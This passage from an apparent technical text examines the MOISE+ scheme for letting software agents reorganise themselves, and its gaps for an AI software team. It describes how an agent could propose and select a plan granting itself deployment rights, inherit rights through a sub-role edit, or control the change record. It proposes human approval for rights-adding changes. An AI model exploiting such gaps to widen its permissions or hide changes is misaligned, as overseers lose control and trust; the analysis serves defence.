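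MOISE's developers deliberately let agents reorganise themselves. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2004), in *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation*, start from the view that no organisation is best in every situation and that the agents working in one can help improve it. They give the job to a special group, whose roles and duties they specify in MOISE+ itself:

1. A monitor decides that the organisation needs to change and reports the problem to the OrgManager.
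2. The OrgManager invites designers, each of which writes a plan of changes, such as adding a role or removing an obligation.
3. A selector chooses one of the plans.
4. The OrgManager carries it out.

A historian records every change. Expert designers must propose a plan, while ordinary members may volunteer one. The 2005 middleware also allowed only a special group to change the specification.

Under this arrangement, the coder on the software team could propose giving itself *deploy_production* but could not make the change alone. This separation of duty is useful but has gaps. Any agent with a role in the organisation may join as an ordinary designer, and Hübner and colleagues make no exception for the selector, so one agent could propose a plan and then choose it. The historian may be the same agent as the OrgManager, so the agent that changes the rules could also control the record of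 those changes. None of the four steps includes a check on whether a plan gives anyone new rights.

Hübner and colleagues tried the scheme with a simulated robot soccer team. The monitor started a reorganisation every 24,000 steps, or five times in a match. Nine designers proposed changes, such as a new formation or larger playing areas, and the selector used reinforcement learning to find the sequence of changes most likely to win. This was a sensible way to choose a formation, but for the software team it would carry the same risk as Lamas's plan to learn its own reorganisations.

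The owner could apply Progent's rule to reorganisation, so that any change that adds rights needs a person's approval. The type of change isn't a reliable guide to whether it adds rights. For example, a small edit to the team's structure could make the coder a sub-role of the deployer, and the coder would then inherit the deployer's missions and, with them, the right to release software. So the checking software would have to compare the tool calls each agent could make before and after the change.
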